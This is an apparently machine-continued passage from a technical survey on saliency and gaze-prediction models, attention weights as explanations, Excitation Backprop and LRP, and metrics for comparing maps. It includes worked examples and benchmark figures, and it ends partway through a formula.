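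Benchmarks often report two scores, AUC and NSS. AUC is the probability that a map ranks a fixated place above another place, with 0.5 being chance. NSS is the map's average value at fixated places, measured in standard deviations above the map's mean, with 0 being chance. A copy of the MIT300 leaderboard, MultiMediate's *MIT/Tuebingen Saliency Benchmark*, gives the Itti-Koch model an AUC of 0.54 and an NSS of 0.41. A different implementation scored 0.77 and 1.06 on CAT2000, which uses different images. The gap is still a reason to check which software produced a published "Itti-Koch" result.

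### Context-aware saliency

Goferman, Zelnik-Manor and Tal designed a second hand-built method, described in *Context-Aware Saliency Detection*, to find the regions that represent a scene, including the background needed to understand it. They contrasted this aim with identifying fixation points and with detecting the dominant object. They tested the method on resizing images without distorting the important parts and on making visual summaries of images. Li and colleagues later applied it to relevance maps to make their Salient Relevance map.

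The algorithm compares small square patches of the image. The dissimilarity of two patches grows with the difference between their colours and shrinks with the distance between their positions:

$$d(p_i,p_j)=\frac{d_{\text{colour}}(p_i,p_j)}{1+c\,d_{\text{position}}(p_i,p_j)}$$

Suppose $c=3$ and two patches have a colour distance of 0.6. If they lie side by side, their dissimilarity is close to 0.6. If they are half an image apart, a position distance of 0.5, it falls to 0.6 / 2.5 = 0.24. Dissimilarity is discounted with distance because background tends to recur across a picture, while the parts of an object lie close together. A patch that closely resembles distant patches is therefore more likely to be background.

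For each patch $p_i$, the program then finds the $K$ most similar patches, $q_1$ to $q_K$, and converts their mean dissimilarity into a saliency value between 0 and 1:

$$S_i=1-\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d(p_i,q_k)\Big)$$

In the invented photograph of the woman on the horse, a patch of plain sky has many near-copies. Its mean dissimilarity to the patches most like it is 0.02, which gives a saliency of 0.02. A patch of the rider's patterned scarf may have no close match, and a mean dissimilarity of 1.2 gives it a saliency of 0.70. The mean must include only the most similar patches. The sky also differs greatly from the horse, the trailer and the grass, so an average over the whole picture would make every patch look unusual.

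The program repeats the calculation at several image sizes and averages the results. Background patches tend to have matches at every size, so averaging increases their contrast with the rest. It then treats the points whose average saliency $\bar S_i$ exceeds a threshold, such as 0.8, as attended, and weakens other points according to their distance from the nearest attended one:

$$\hat S_i=\bar S_i\,\big(1-d_{\text{attended}}(i)\big)$$

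With distances scaled from 0 to 1, a point's average saliency of 0.5 falls to 0.45 at a distance of 0.1 and to 0.10 at a distance of 0.8. This step brightens the area around conspicuous points, based on the idea that people see a scene as organised around a few centres. The method can also add high-level information, such as the output of a face detector.

Its main weakness is that it picks out only the edge of a large, even-coloured object, because the patches inside resemble each other and so don't count as unusual. In *What Makes a Patch Distinct?*, Margolin, Tal and Zelnik-Manor (2013), two of whom had helped design the algorithm, show it marking mostly the outline of a statue.

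### DeepGaze and the reuse of classifier features

Contrast alone predicts gaze poorly because people look at objects, especially faces and text. Earlier researchers added separate detectors for faces, people and cars. A deep network could in principle learn such features from gaze data, but most gaze datasets had no more than about 1,000 images, far too few to train one.

Kümmerer, Theis and Bethge (2014), in *Deep Gaze I*, avoided the problem by reusing AlexNet. They removed its fully connected layers, left the remaining weights unchanged, and took the 256 feature maps $r_k$ from the last convolutional layer. Their model adds up these maps with learned weights $w_k$ and blurs the result with a Gaussian filter $G_\sigma$. It then adds a map $c$ of the centre bias, the general tendency to look near the middle, and a softmax converts the total into a probability for each location:

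$$o(x,y)=\Big(\sum_k w_k r_k * G_\sigma\Big)(x,y)+\alpha\,c(x,y),\qquad p(x,y)=\frac{e^{o(x,y)}}{\sum_{x',y'}e^{o(x',y')}}$$

Training adjusts only the 256 weights, the width of the blur and the strength $\alpha$ of the centre bias so that the recorded fixations receive high probabilities, and 463 images were enough for this.

Kümmerer and colleagues compared DeepGaze I with two baselines. The lower baseline was a map of where people look in other images, and the upper baseline was a prediction from other viewers' fixations on the same image. DeepGaze I covered 56% of the distance between them, and the best earlier model covered 34%. A version using all of AlexNet's layers reached 83% on the training images, even for viewers whose fixations it had not seen, but it predicted fixations on new images less well because it had overfitted to the training images rather than to the viewers.

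The feature map with the largest weight responded to faces, and the one with the second-largest weight responded to text. The third responded to things that stood out from their surroundings, such as two people in a desert. AlexNet was trained on images labelled by object category, with no information about gaze, so it developed these responses as a by-product of learning to classify.

DeepGaze II took its features from VGG-19, a deeper version of VGG-16, and again left the classifier's weights unchanged. It replaced the single weighted sum with a small trained network that combines the features at each location. Its AUC on MIT300 was 0.876, compared with 0.844 for DeepGaze I.

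### Predicting gaze without gaze training

If a classifier already responds to things people look at, its features might predict fixations without any fitting. Zanca and Gori (2018), in *Visual Attention driven by Convolutional Features*, tested this with Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet. They took an equally weighted average of the last convolutional layer's 2,048 feature maps, each 8 by 8 cells, and enlarged the result to the image's size.

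On CAT2000, the averaged map had an AUC of 0.80 and an NSS of 1.18, slightly better than the Itti-Koch model's 0.77 and 1.06. SAM, a network trained on gaze, reached 0.88 and 2.38. The classifier's activations clearly had some relation to gaze, but the comparison lacks an important baseline, a map that ignores the image and contains only the centre bias. Such a map has an AUC of 0.84 and an NSS of 2.09 on the MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark's *results CAT2000* page. When Zanca and Gori added a centre bias to their own map, its AUC also rose to 0.84, but its NSS was almost unchanged at 1.17. Small differences in evaluation may affect these figures, but they provide little evidence that the averaged features predicted more than a preference for the middle of the image.

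*Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (He, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2019) later found almost no match between where people look and the average of the last convolutional feature maps in a VGG network adjusted to recognise types of scene. The NSS was 0.12 for images that the network classified correctly and 0.11 for the others. This experiment used another network and SALICON images, so the change of task may not be the only reason for the lower score. Still, the result rules out the general claim that a classifier's average activation shows where people look.

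### The strongest models of 2025 and 2026

Later models used features from larger networks, and from several at once. DeepGaze IIE averaged predictions based on different networks and led the main benchmarks until 2025. *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge, 2025) then introduced the model now known as DeepGaze MSDB. It combines features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. CLIP captures the overall scene well, and DINOv2 captures precise local detail. The part of the model that turns these features into a gaze map has only 26,460 learned weights.

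The 2025 work also showed how much predictions depend on the recording conditions. A model trained on one dataset and tested on another lost more than 40% of its information gain, a measure of how much better it predicts fixations than the centre bias does. Training on four other datasets instead of one left 58% of that loss. Kümmerer and colleagues then gave each dataset fewer than 20 adjustable numbers of its own, for properties such as the centre bias, the spread of fixations and the object sizes that attract gaze. Adjusting only these numbers closed 76% of the remaining gap, and 50 images were nearly enough to set them. A predicted saliency map therefore describes gaze under particular viewing conditions, including how large the image appeared and how long people saw it.

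In May 2026, Agrawal and colleagues still listed DeepGaze MSDB as the best model on all three benchmark datasets. By the older method of estimating human consistency, it predicted a viewer's fixations on two of them better than other viewers' fixations did:

| AUC | DeepGaze MSDB | Other viewers, older estimate | Other viewers, revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT300 | 89.4% | 89.9% | 90.5% |
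| CAT2000 | 88.7% | 88.5% | 89.1% |
| COCO-Freeview | 89.7% | 88.3% | 90.0% |

The revised estimate combines other viewers' fixations, blurred by the new method, with the centre bias and DeepGaze MSDB's own prediction. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this is not circular, because the model contributes knowledge from other images and the other viewers contribute knowledge about this one. That is a fair defence of the estimate as a ceiling. However, a mixture that includes the model and whose weights are fitted can hardly score much below the model, so it is unsurprising that the ceiling now lies above it. The size of the gap is more informative. On MIT300, the mixture scores 0.19 bits per fixation higher than the model, so it gives fixated places about 14% more probability on average.

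Two of the model's six worst remaining errors were on paintings. In other images, it failed to predict that people would look at objects that mattered only because of the composition, such as road markings in front of a river. It also assigned higher saliency to large, decorative lettering than to text with an important meaning, such as an artist's name on a small ticket.

### What the predictors have learned

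A network that predicts gaze is as hard to understand as a classifier, and researchers have tried to explain these networks too. In *What Catches the Eye?*, He, Borji and colleagues (2018) compared the feature maps inside four of them with recorded fixations on MIT1003. They scored each feature map by its five best matches and called the highest-scoring ones fixation detectors. To find out what the detectors responded to, they ran the networks on 63,305 images with labelled objects and parts.

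Only about 1% to 4% of the feature maps qualified as fixation detectors. Most of these detectors responded to people and common animals, especially heads. Networks with a larger share of detectors predicted gaze better (correlation 0.94), but four networks are too few to establish a trend. The scoring also favours a feature map that matches gaze very well in five pictures and badly elsewhere. Above all, a match with gaze does not show that the network's output depends on the feature.

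He and colleagues (2019) studied how a VGG-16 classifier's features change when it learns to predict gaze. They labelled the places people looked at in 700 images as heads, text, vehicles and so on, and measured how strongly the best-matching feature maps responded there. In the last convolutional layer, training raised the NSS for people's heads from 1.21 to as much as 3.38, but for text only from 1.10 to 1.38. Before gaze training, earlier layers already scored 3.46 for heads and 2.40 for text. Training apparently brought information from these earlier layers into the last one, favouring heads over text.

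They also tested the models on 80 artificial displays in which one item stands out, for example by its colour or tilt. The learned models marked the odd item less clearly than the hand-built ones did. DeepGaze II scored 1.66, compared with 2.57 for GBVS and 3.65 for another contrast-based model. Middle layers of the VGG network responded to the odd item, but the response faded towards the output. No one recorded gaze on these displays, so the test relies on the safe assumption that people would look at the odd item. The result shows that a model can score highly on photographs without reproducing one of the best-known effects in human attention.

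In *What Do Deep Saliency Models Learn about Visual Attention?*, Chen, Jiang and Zhao (2023) measured how much each learned pattern contributes to the saliency prediction, rather than only matching features with gaze. They rebuilt the end of the network so that it first computes how strongly each of 1,000 learned patterns is present at a location, then predicts saliency as a weighted sum of these strengths. A pattern's weight shows whether it raises or lowers the prediction. To name the patterns, they checked which labelled objects, actions and properties overlapped with the areas where each pattern was strongest.

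Faces, actions such as snowboarding, animals, vehicles and text raised predicted saliency, while sky, ground and general scenery lowered it. The first round of gaze training mainly taught the models to discount sky, because training on ImageNet's close-up photographs had done little to make the original features represent it. The weights also varied with the training data: in a model trained on the MIT images, vehicles lowered predicted saliency, perhaps because those photographs often showed vehicles beside something more interesting. The models failed when they had to choose between similar things, such as several elephants, and on nearly empty scenes, where viewers also disagreed with one another.

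The weights are part of the calculation, so they are better evidence of what drives the output than a correlation with gaze. However, they come from a rebuilt and retrained network. Chen and colleagues defend this by showing that the new network predicts gaze about as well as the original. The names given to the patterns are less certain than the weights, since a pattern that overlaps with beards may respond to faces instead.

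None of these three studies used LRP. A user could apply it to a fixation predictor, but would first have to choose an output to divide among the pixels, such as the score at one location before the softmax. The resulting relevance map would explain why the model predicts that people will look there.

### Why a predicted map does not explain the classifier

DeepGaze I, Grad-CAM and the averaged map of Zanca and Gori all add up feature maps from a late layer of a classifier, but they weight the maps differently. Grad-CAM takes its weights from the gradient of one class score, DeepGaze I fits them to recorded gaze, and the averaged map gives every feature map the same weight. Only Grad-CAM's weights contain information about how the classifier reaches a particular class.

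A layer might have one feature map for faces and another for trailers. In the horse photograph, the face map is 4 at the rider's face, the trailer map is 4 at the trailer, and both are 0 elsewhere. If the "horse" score depends on trailers and ignores faces, Grad-CAM's weights might be 0 for faces and 0.5 for trailers, giving 0 at the face and 2 at the trailer. Weights fitted to gaze might be 0.9 for faces and 0.1 for trailers, giving 3.6 at the face and 0.4 at the trailer. Equal weights of 0.5 would give 2 at both. The predicted saliency map would obscure the classifier's reliance on the trailer as a shortcut, even though the saliency model uses that classifier's own features and may predict gaze correctly.

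Retraining the borrowed features makes a saliency model differ even more from the original classifier. He and colleagues trained two copies of a VGG network on the same images, one to predict gaze and one to recognise scenes. The response to people's heads was 1.21 before this training, and it rose to 2.51 in the gaze predictor and fell to 0.47 in the scene recogniser.

DeepGaze I's map would fail the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues as an explanation of AlexNet's classifications. A faithful explanation would have to change if the weights in AlexNet's three fully connected layers were replaced with random numbers. DeepGaze I does not use those layers, so its map would stay the same.

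## Attention inside the network and its relation to relevance

Unlike a predicted saliency map, the attention weights in a convolutional network are part of the network's computation. But a high weight shows only that the features at that location passed through the attention module at nearly full strength. Their effect on the class score depends on the features themselves and on later layers.

### How a network computes attention weights

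A common module of this kind is the convolutional block attention module, which *CBAM* (2018) introduced. It first multiplies each whole feature map by a number between 0 and 1, a step known as channel attention. For spatial attention, it then takes the average and the maximum of all the feature values at each place and slides a 7-by-7 filter $f$ over the two resulting grids. A sigmoid function, $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$, turns each result into a weight between 0 and 1:

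$$m_i=\sigma\big(f[\mathrm{avg}(F),\,\mathrm{max}(F)]_i\big),\qquad F'_{k,i}=m_i\,F_{k,i}$$

Here $F_{k,i}$ is the value of feature map $k$ at place $i$, and the same weight $m_i$ multiplies every feature at that place. Training adjusts the filter together with the rest of the network to reduce classification errors.

Captioning and language models usually normalise the weights with a softmax instead, so the weights add up to 1 and a place can gain weight only if others lose it. With a sigmoid, every place could have a weight near 1. The survey *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision* (2021) notes that the convolutional design is also limited because each weight depends only on features within the filter's window.

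The invented horse photograph shows how a location can have a high attention weight but contribute nothing to the score. As before, the face feature map is 4 at the rider's face and the trailer map is 4 at the trailer. Before the sigmoid, the attention module outputs 2 at the face and 0 at the trailer, which gives weights of 0.88 and 0.50. The weighted features are therefore 3.52 and 2. If the "horse" score ignores the face feature and adds half the trailer feature, the face contributes 0 and the trailer contributes 1. The attention map is brightest on the face, even though setting the face's weight to zero would not change the score.

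A softmax over just these two places would give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the score would be 0.24. The face contributes nothing directly, but removing it before the softmax would raise the trailer's weight to 1 and the score to 2. A place can therefore affect the output by reducing the weights of other places, and neither its own weight nor its direct contribution measures that effect.

The module also computes its weights before the network computes any class score, so its map is the same for "horse" and "trailer". The map therefore cannot explain why the network scored one class higher than the other.

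Papers that use the module often make stronger claims about it. *CBAM* reports that it makes the network focus on the target object. *Learning Efficient, Explainable and Discriminative Representations for Pulmonary Nodules Classification* (2021), on lung scans, says it gives partial insight into the network's reasoning. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) places it after the last convolutional layer and says its spatial weights locate tumour-relevant regions and suppress the skull. The formula does not guarantee this, because training could also raise the weights at a mark on the skull if that mark helped to classify the training scans.

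### The argument that attention explains a decision

The case for reading attention weights as an explanation rests on three premises:

1. The features at a place describe the input at that place.
2. The network multiplies those features by the attention weight, so places with larger weights contribute more to the output.
3. Different weights would have produced a different output.

If all three premises hold, the places with the highest weights were responsible for the decision. The horse example shows that the second premise can fail even though the multiplication happens, because the features at two places may differ in size and in their effect on the score.

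Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the argument on text. Their main models read a passage in both directions with a recurrent network, then combined the features of all the words using softmax weights. They compared these weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in output after deleting the word. On film reviews from the IMDB dataset, the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ, from −1 to 1) was 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.30 with deletion. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, the correlation with the gradient was only 0.08 to 0.13. For a simpler network that processed each word separately, this correlation was about 0.65 on both datasets.

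In a recurrent network, the features stored at one word also contain information about its neighbours, so a high attention weight on a word such as "waste" need not mean that the word itself decided the output. Convolutional networks also mix information from neighbouring positions. In VGG-16, each cell of the last convolutional layer receives input from a window of 196 by 196 pixels, most of a 224-by-224 image. An attention map computed at that layer therefore looks more precise than it is when laid over the photograph. Jain and Wallace nevertheless thought that carefully designed convolutional models might behave better than recurrent ones.

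They then tested the third premise by changing the weights while keeping the features fixed. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste". A very different set emphasised "was" and gave practically the same output. For many texts, they found weights that differed greatly from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. The clearest exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words are decisive and changing the weights did change the output.

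### The reply, and what the two papers agree on

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had set these separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would compute them. A second explanation also does not make the first one false. If two places hold identical evidence and the network gives all its weight to one of them, moving the weight to the other would leave the output unchanged, even though the original output came from the first place.

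Wiegreffe and Pinter first replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones. On two sets of news texts, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, fell by less than 0.01. They dropped those datasets because attention can hardly explain a model's decisions if the model does not need it. They also retrained the same model from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary without deliberate changes. On the diabetes records without the diagnosis, the weights varied so much that Jain and Wallace's altered weights looked less remarkable.

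In their strictest test, they trained an entire network to imitate the original outputs while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. On the film reviews, this network had an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with very different attention weights. The weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had obtained by changing each text's weights separately, but a trained network could still reach the same decisions with different attention.

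Finally, they gave various sets of weights to a simple network that processes words without context. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this network too. The table gives its F1 scores:

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
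| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights trained to differ from the originals | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly contain information, and except on the anaemia records the alternatives were much worse. A second network's success is evidence that the highlighted words are useful for the task, but it does not show how the first network used them. On faithfulness, the two papers are closer than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their imitation networks should concern anyone who wants attention to provide the one faithful explanation, and they defend attention mainly as a plausible explanation.

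Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether attention maps increase people's trust in a model and their reliance on it, even in tasks where the attention weights correlate well with other importance measures. They concluded from their experiments with people that attention cannot serve as an explanation. This result concerns the maps' usefulness to people rather than their faithfulness to the model, since a faithful map of a bad model ought to lower trust in it.

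### Evidence from vision-language models

The clearest evidence for vision comes from models that answer questions about images. Most of these are transformers, which divide an image into small patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Each token also has a second list of numbers, called its value. When the model processes a word, it computes softmax weights over the image and text tokens, multiplies each token's value by its weight, and adds up the results. A token whose value contains only numbers close to zero therefore contributes little, even if its weight is high.

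Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found that such models keep giving high weights to certain image tokens unrelated to the word. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these tokens stayed in the same positions whether the word was "knife" or "cup", and removing them hardly affected the answers. The researchers called them visual attention sinks, after similar tokens in language models. *VisiPruner* (2025) reports that these tokens have much smaller values than others, which would explain why their high weights matter so little.

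Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) examined ten models in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. They counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 100 times the average attention weight and lay outside the object in question. In seven of the models, sinks received between about a quarter and four fifths of the attention given to the image. They then altered the sinks so that they no longer attracted attention, without changing their values. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the patch with the most attention was never on the object before this change and was on it in 41% of images afterwards, but the model's accuracy stayed at 73%.

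In models from the Gemma-4 family, by contrast, the sinks had values of ordinary size and dominated the attention module's output, so the same pattern of weights can accompany a large contribution to the output or almost none. Researchers also disagree about whether moving the sinks' weight elsewhere helps. Kang and colleagues reported better performance after redistributing it over the image in selected parts of the model. Zhang, Martin and colleagues found that forcing it onto the image raised attention to the object by up to 2.6 times without improving accuracy.

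None of these models is a convolutional network with an attention module, so the percentages do not apply to such networks. The softmax may be part of the cause, because its weights must add up to one even when little of that weight is useful. Sigmoid weights in a module like CBAM have no such constraint. The experiments do show that high attention can occur with a negligible contribution in trained vision models, not only in invented examples.

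### From a model of human attention to Excitation Backprop

Excitation Backprop combines relevance propagation with a theory of visual attention. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) starts from Selective Tuning, John Tsotsos's model of human visual attention. In that model, signals first travel up through a pyramid of neurons, and then a second process travels down from a chosen neuron at the top. In each layer, the neurons feeding into the current winner compete, and the process continues down from the strongest. This winner-take-all selection traces a path back to a region of the image and produces a binary map, in which each neuron is either selected or not.

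Zhang, Lin and colleagues replaced the fixed winners with probabilities. Imagine a walker who starts at the output neuron of the chosen class and steps down one layer at a time. From an upper neuron $k$, the walker moves to a lower neuron $j$ with a probability proportional to the activation $a_j$ times the weight $w_{jk}$, and never follows a negative weight:

$$P(j\,|\,k)=\frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}^+},\qquad P_j=\sum_k P(j\,|\,k)\,P_k$$

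The value of neuron $j$ on the map is the probability $P_j$ that the walker passes through it. The method assumes that activations are never negative, as after a ReLU, and that a higher activation means a more confident detection of some feature.

Under that first assumption, $a_j w_{jk}^+$ is the positive part of the contribution $z_{jk}=a_jw_{jk}$ used in LRP. The positive-only rule can then be written with the same probabilities:

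$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_i z_{ik}^+}\,R_k=\sum_k P(j\,|\,k)\,R_k$$

The two methods differ only in their starting value. Excitation Backprop starts with a probability of 1 at the chosen class, and LRP starts with the class score $f$. Every later step is a weighted sum, so the factor $f$ carries through unchanged and $R_j=f\,P_j$ in every layer. This equality holds only if LRP leaves biases out of the denominator. It can also fail at pixels with negative values, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues did not propagate to those pixels.

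In the small network from the earlier LRP example, the inputs were 1 and 2, the hidden neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ had activations 3 and 1, and the score was $2h_1-h_2=5$. The walker cannot follow the negative weight to $h_2$, so it moves to $h_1$ with probability 1. The inputs contribute 1 and 2 to $h_1$, so the walker reaches the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. Multiplying these probabilities by the score of 5 gives 1.67 and 3.33, the same values as the positive-only rule. Choosing the single strongest contribution at each step would select only the second input.

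### Contrastive maps and their failures

In deep networks, Excitation Backprop has the same weakness as the positive-only rule. Its maps for different classes become similar, because after many random steps the walker's position hardly depends on where it started. In one photograph used by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, the map for "elephant" also highlighted a zebra. They created a "not elephant" output by reversing the signs of the elephant output's weights, then subtracted its probabilities from those for "elephant".

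In the small network, the walker from the reversed output goes through $h_2$ to the first input, so the subtraction leaves only the second input, as in the contrastive relevance map. The result depends on the negative connection that plain Excitation Backprop ignores.

To compare methods, Zhang, Lin and colleagues checked whether the highest point of each map lay on the named object. The table gives the percentage of hits for the network GoogleNet on two photograph collections, averaged over object categories:

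| Method | PASCAL VOC07 | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Always the centre of the image | 69.5 | 27.7 |
| LRP | 72.8 | 40.2 |
| Gradient saliency map | 79.3 | 42.6 |
| Excitation Backprop | 79.3 | 43.6 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 85.1 | 53.8 |

The LRP maps were made with the LRP developers' software and had pixel-level detail, while the Excitation Backprop maps stopped at an intermediate layer, so the gap between them does not contradict the equivalence of the two rules. On VOC07, a method that ignores the image scores 69.5%, so most of the accuracy in that column reflects where photographers place objects.

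As in other localisation tests, a map that misses the object can still be faithful to the network if the network relies on cues that accompany the object. The contrastive map for "sink" highlighted the tap, probably because the two occur together in the training images. A contrastive map for "father" mostly highlighted the child.

Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2017), in *Excitation Backprop for RNNs*, extended the method to video and met the same problem. The plain version pointed to the person performing the action in 61.5% of cases, and the contrastive version in 39.1%. The contrastive map marked the waves for surfing and the hoop for a basketball dunk. People appear in nearly every action, so they do little to distinguish one action from another. The ranking reversed because the score counted only hits on people.

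### Whether the shared rule makes network attention human-like

Zhang, Lin and colleagues took their idea from a theory of human attention, while LRP's developers wanted to divide a network's output score among its inputs and used no theory of vision. Since both arrived at the same rule, the rule's form is not evidence that a network selects information as people do. The two methods' maps are identical up to scale, so if one resembles human gaze, the other does too, and the resemblance must come from the image and the network's learned weights.

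Replacing winners with probabilities also removed much of what made Selective Tuning a theory of selection, because the losing neurons keep a share of the probability. More importantly, Excitation Backprop's downward pass runs after the network has computed its score and only traces that calculation, without changing it. In theories of human attention, by contrast, goals and expectations influence the competition between neurons and so alter what a person perceives. "Top-down attention" accurately describes the direction of the pass, but the method does not give a network the ability to attend.

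### What relevance adds to attention in captioning models

Image captioning models offer a direct comparison, because they contain attention modules and researchers can also apply LRP to them. In *Explain and Improve*, Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) studied models that use a convolutional network to turn an image into features and then write a caption one word at a time. One of their attention modules combines the features $I_i$ of the image regions with a summary $s$ of the text so far:

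$$c=(1-\beta)\sum_i \alpha_i I_i+\beta s$$

The usual heat map shows the weights $\alpha_i$, which add up to one whatever $\beta$ is. If $\beta$ is 0.9 and a region has an $\alpha_i$ of 0.8, the region looks dominant, but the model multiplies its features by only $(1 - 0.9) \times 0.8 = 0.08$. The model also passes its memory of the earlier words to the layers that choose the next word, bypassing the attention module. An attention map therefore cannot show how much of a word's score came from the image and how much from the earlier words. Since no weight is negative, it also cannot show which regions lowered the word's score.

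Sun and colleagues used LRP to divide each word's score among the pixels and the earlier words. They treated the attention weights as fixed multipliers and passed relevance only to the features. In the horse example, this would correctly give the rider's face a relevance of zero. In the softmax version, it would miss the face's indirect effect of drawing weight away from the trailer, because no relevance passes through the calculation of the weights. For the convolutional layers they used the positive-only rule, which Excitation Backprop also uses. The negative relevance in their maps therefore comes from the caption-writing layers above, where they used the epsilon rule.

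One test covered the 20 patches with the highest relevance and checked whether the model still produced the same object word. Across 9,645 words, covering the patches chosen by LRP made the word disappear more often than covering those chosen by attention. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM also beat attention. All three methods produce finely detailed maps, so part of their advantage may come from resolution. Guided Backpropagation's success is another reason for caution, because its maps barely change when a network's upper layers are randomised.

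A second test removed the three earlier words that each method scored as most relevant. Removing the words LRP chose lowered the probability of the next word more often, and by a larger amount, than removing words chosen by the gradient-based methods or at random. Attention over image regions gives no scores for words, so the test could not include it.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the maps could detect hallucinated words, which name objects that are not in the picture. They used 715 hallucinated and 1,027 correct words. The best LRP measure, the 5th percentile of a map's pixel values, had an AUC of 0.602, where 0.5 is chance. The best measure from attention maps reached 0.560, and $1-\beta$, a single number that the attention module already computes, reached 0.601. LRP therefore had a small advantage over the attention maps but almost none over $1-\beta$.

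### Fine-tuning a captioning model with relevance

Sun and colleagues then used relevance to change the model. For each predicted word other than common function words, they computed the relevance of every feature entering the final layer, scaled it to lie between −1 and 1, and added 1. They multiplied each feature by its result, so the strongest supporting feature could double and the strongest opposing one could fall to zero. The model predicted the word again from these adjusted features, and training, which needed no extra labels, corrected its errors on the new prediction.

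They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning in eight model versions on each of two datasets, measuring how precisely the models used the most frequent object words. Precision rose in all eight versions on Flickr30K, by 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points. It rose in five and fell slightly in three on the larger MSCOCO2017. CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions, fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons, mostly by small amounts.

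The researchers left out recall because they wanted better-grounded captions rather than complete lists of objects. A model that used the frequent words less often might also have gained precision. Some corrections were clearly useful, such as removing a cake from the caption of a picture that had none. The gains show that relevance scores can guide training, especially on the smaller dataset with its less balanced vocabulary. They do not confirm that the pixel maps are faithful, because the method uses relevance only in the final layer and never computes a pixel map.

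## How agreement between two maps is measured

Comparing a relevance map with a fixation map by eye is unreliable. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, cite an experiment in which people judged the similarity of maps mostly by their brightest areas. Researchers therefore calculate a score, which depends on which of many measures they choose and how they prepare the two maps. The score means little without an uninformative map's score for comparison.

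### Nine measures on four cells

A four-cell image can show how the measures differ. Suppose 70% of viewers' fixations fall in the first cell and 10% in each of the others, so the gaze map is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The measures compare three other maps with it. A diffuse map, (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), is brightest in the correct cell but has little contrast. A sharp map, (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), is brightest in the wrong cell, and a blank map has 0.25 everywhere.

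Pearson correlation measures whether two maps rise above and fall below their own averages in the same places. If $P_i$ is the value of the competing map in cell $i$, $Q_i$ is the value of the gaze map, and $\bar P$ and $\bar Q$ are their averages, then

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (P_i-\bar P)(Q_i-\bar Q)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (P_i-\bar P)^2\,\sum_i (Q_i-\bar Q)^2}}$$

The diffuse map's values differ from their average by 0.15, −0.05, −0.05 and −0.05. These differences are exactly a third of the gaze map's, so the Pearson correlation between the two maps is 1. Pearson correlation ignores contrast and overall brightness. It is undefined for the blank map because the formula divides zero by zero, but benchmarks usually record it as 0.

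Spearman correlation replaces each pixel's value with its rank and then applies the Pearson formula, so only the order of the pixels matters. Most pixels in a real heat map are nearly black, and their order affects the score as much as the order of the bright ones.

Histogram similarity (SIM) adds up the smaller of the two values in each cell, after scaling each map to a total of 1:

$$\mathrm{SIM}=\sum_i \min(P_i,Q_i)=1-\tfrac12\sum_i |P_i-Q_i|$$

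The diffuse map gets 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7, so it loses points for its low contrast. Cosine similarity resembles Pearson correlation without the subtraction of the averages:

$$\cos(P,Q)=\frac{\sum_i P_iQ_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i P_i^2\,\sum_i Q_i^2}}$$

Two maps without negative values can never have a negative cosine, and they can score well merely because both have some brightness everywhere.

Jensen-Shannon similarity treats the maps as probability distributions and compares each with their average, $M=(P+Q)/2$:

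$$\mathrm{JSS}=1-\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}-\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

It runs from 0, for maps that share no cells, to 1 for identical maps.

Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) and AUC, which benchmarks also use for gaze prediction, take the recorded fixations instead of a blurred gaze map. With $n$ fixations at the places $x_1$ to $x_n$, and $\sigma_P$ for the standard deviation of the map's values,

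$$\mathrm{NSS}=\frac1n\sum_{f=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_f)-\bar P}{\sigma_P}$$

In the diffuse map, the first cell's value is 1.73 standard deviations above the mean and the others are 0.58 below it. With seven fixations in the first cell and one in each of the other three, NSS is (7 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58) / 10 = 1.04. AUC compares each fixated cell with a randomly chosen one and counts ties as half.

Mean absolute error (MAE) averages the differences $|P_i-Q_i|$ over all cells, so lower is better. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which engineers designed for comparing photographs, works on small windows of the two maps and averages the results:

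$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\bar P\bar Q+C_1)(2\sigma_{PQ}+C_2)}{(\bar P^2+\bar Q^2+C_1)(\sigma_P^2+\sigma_Q^2+C_2)}$$

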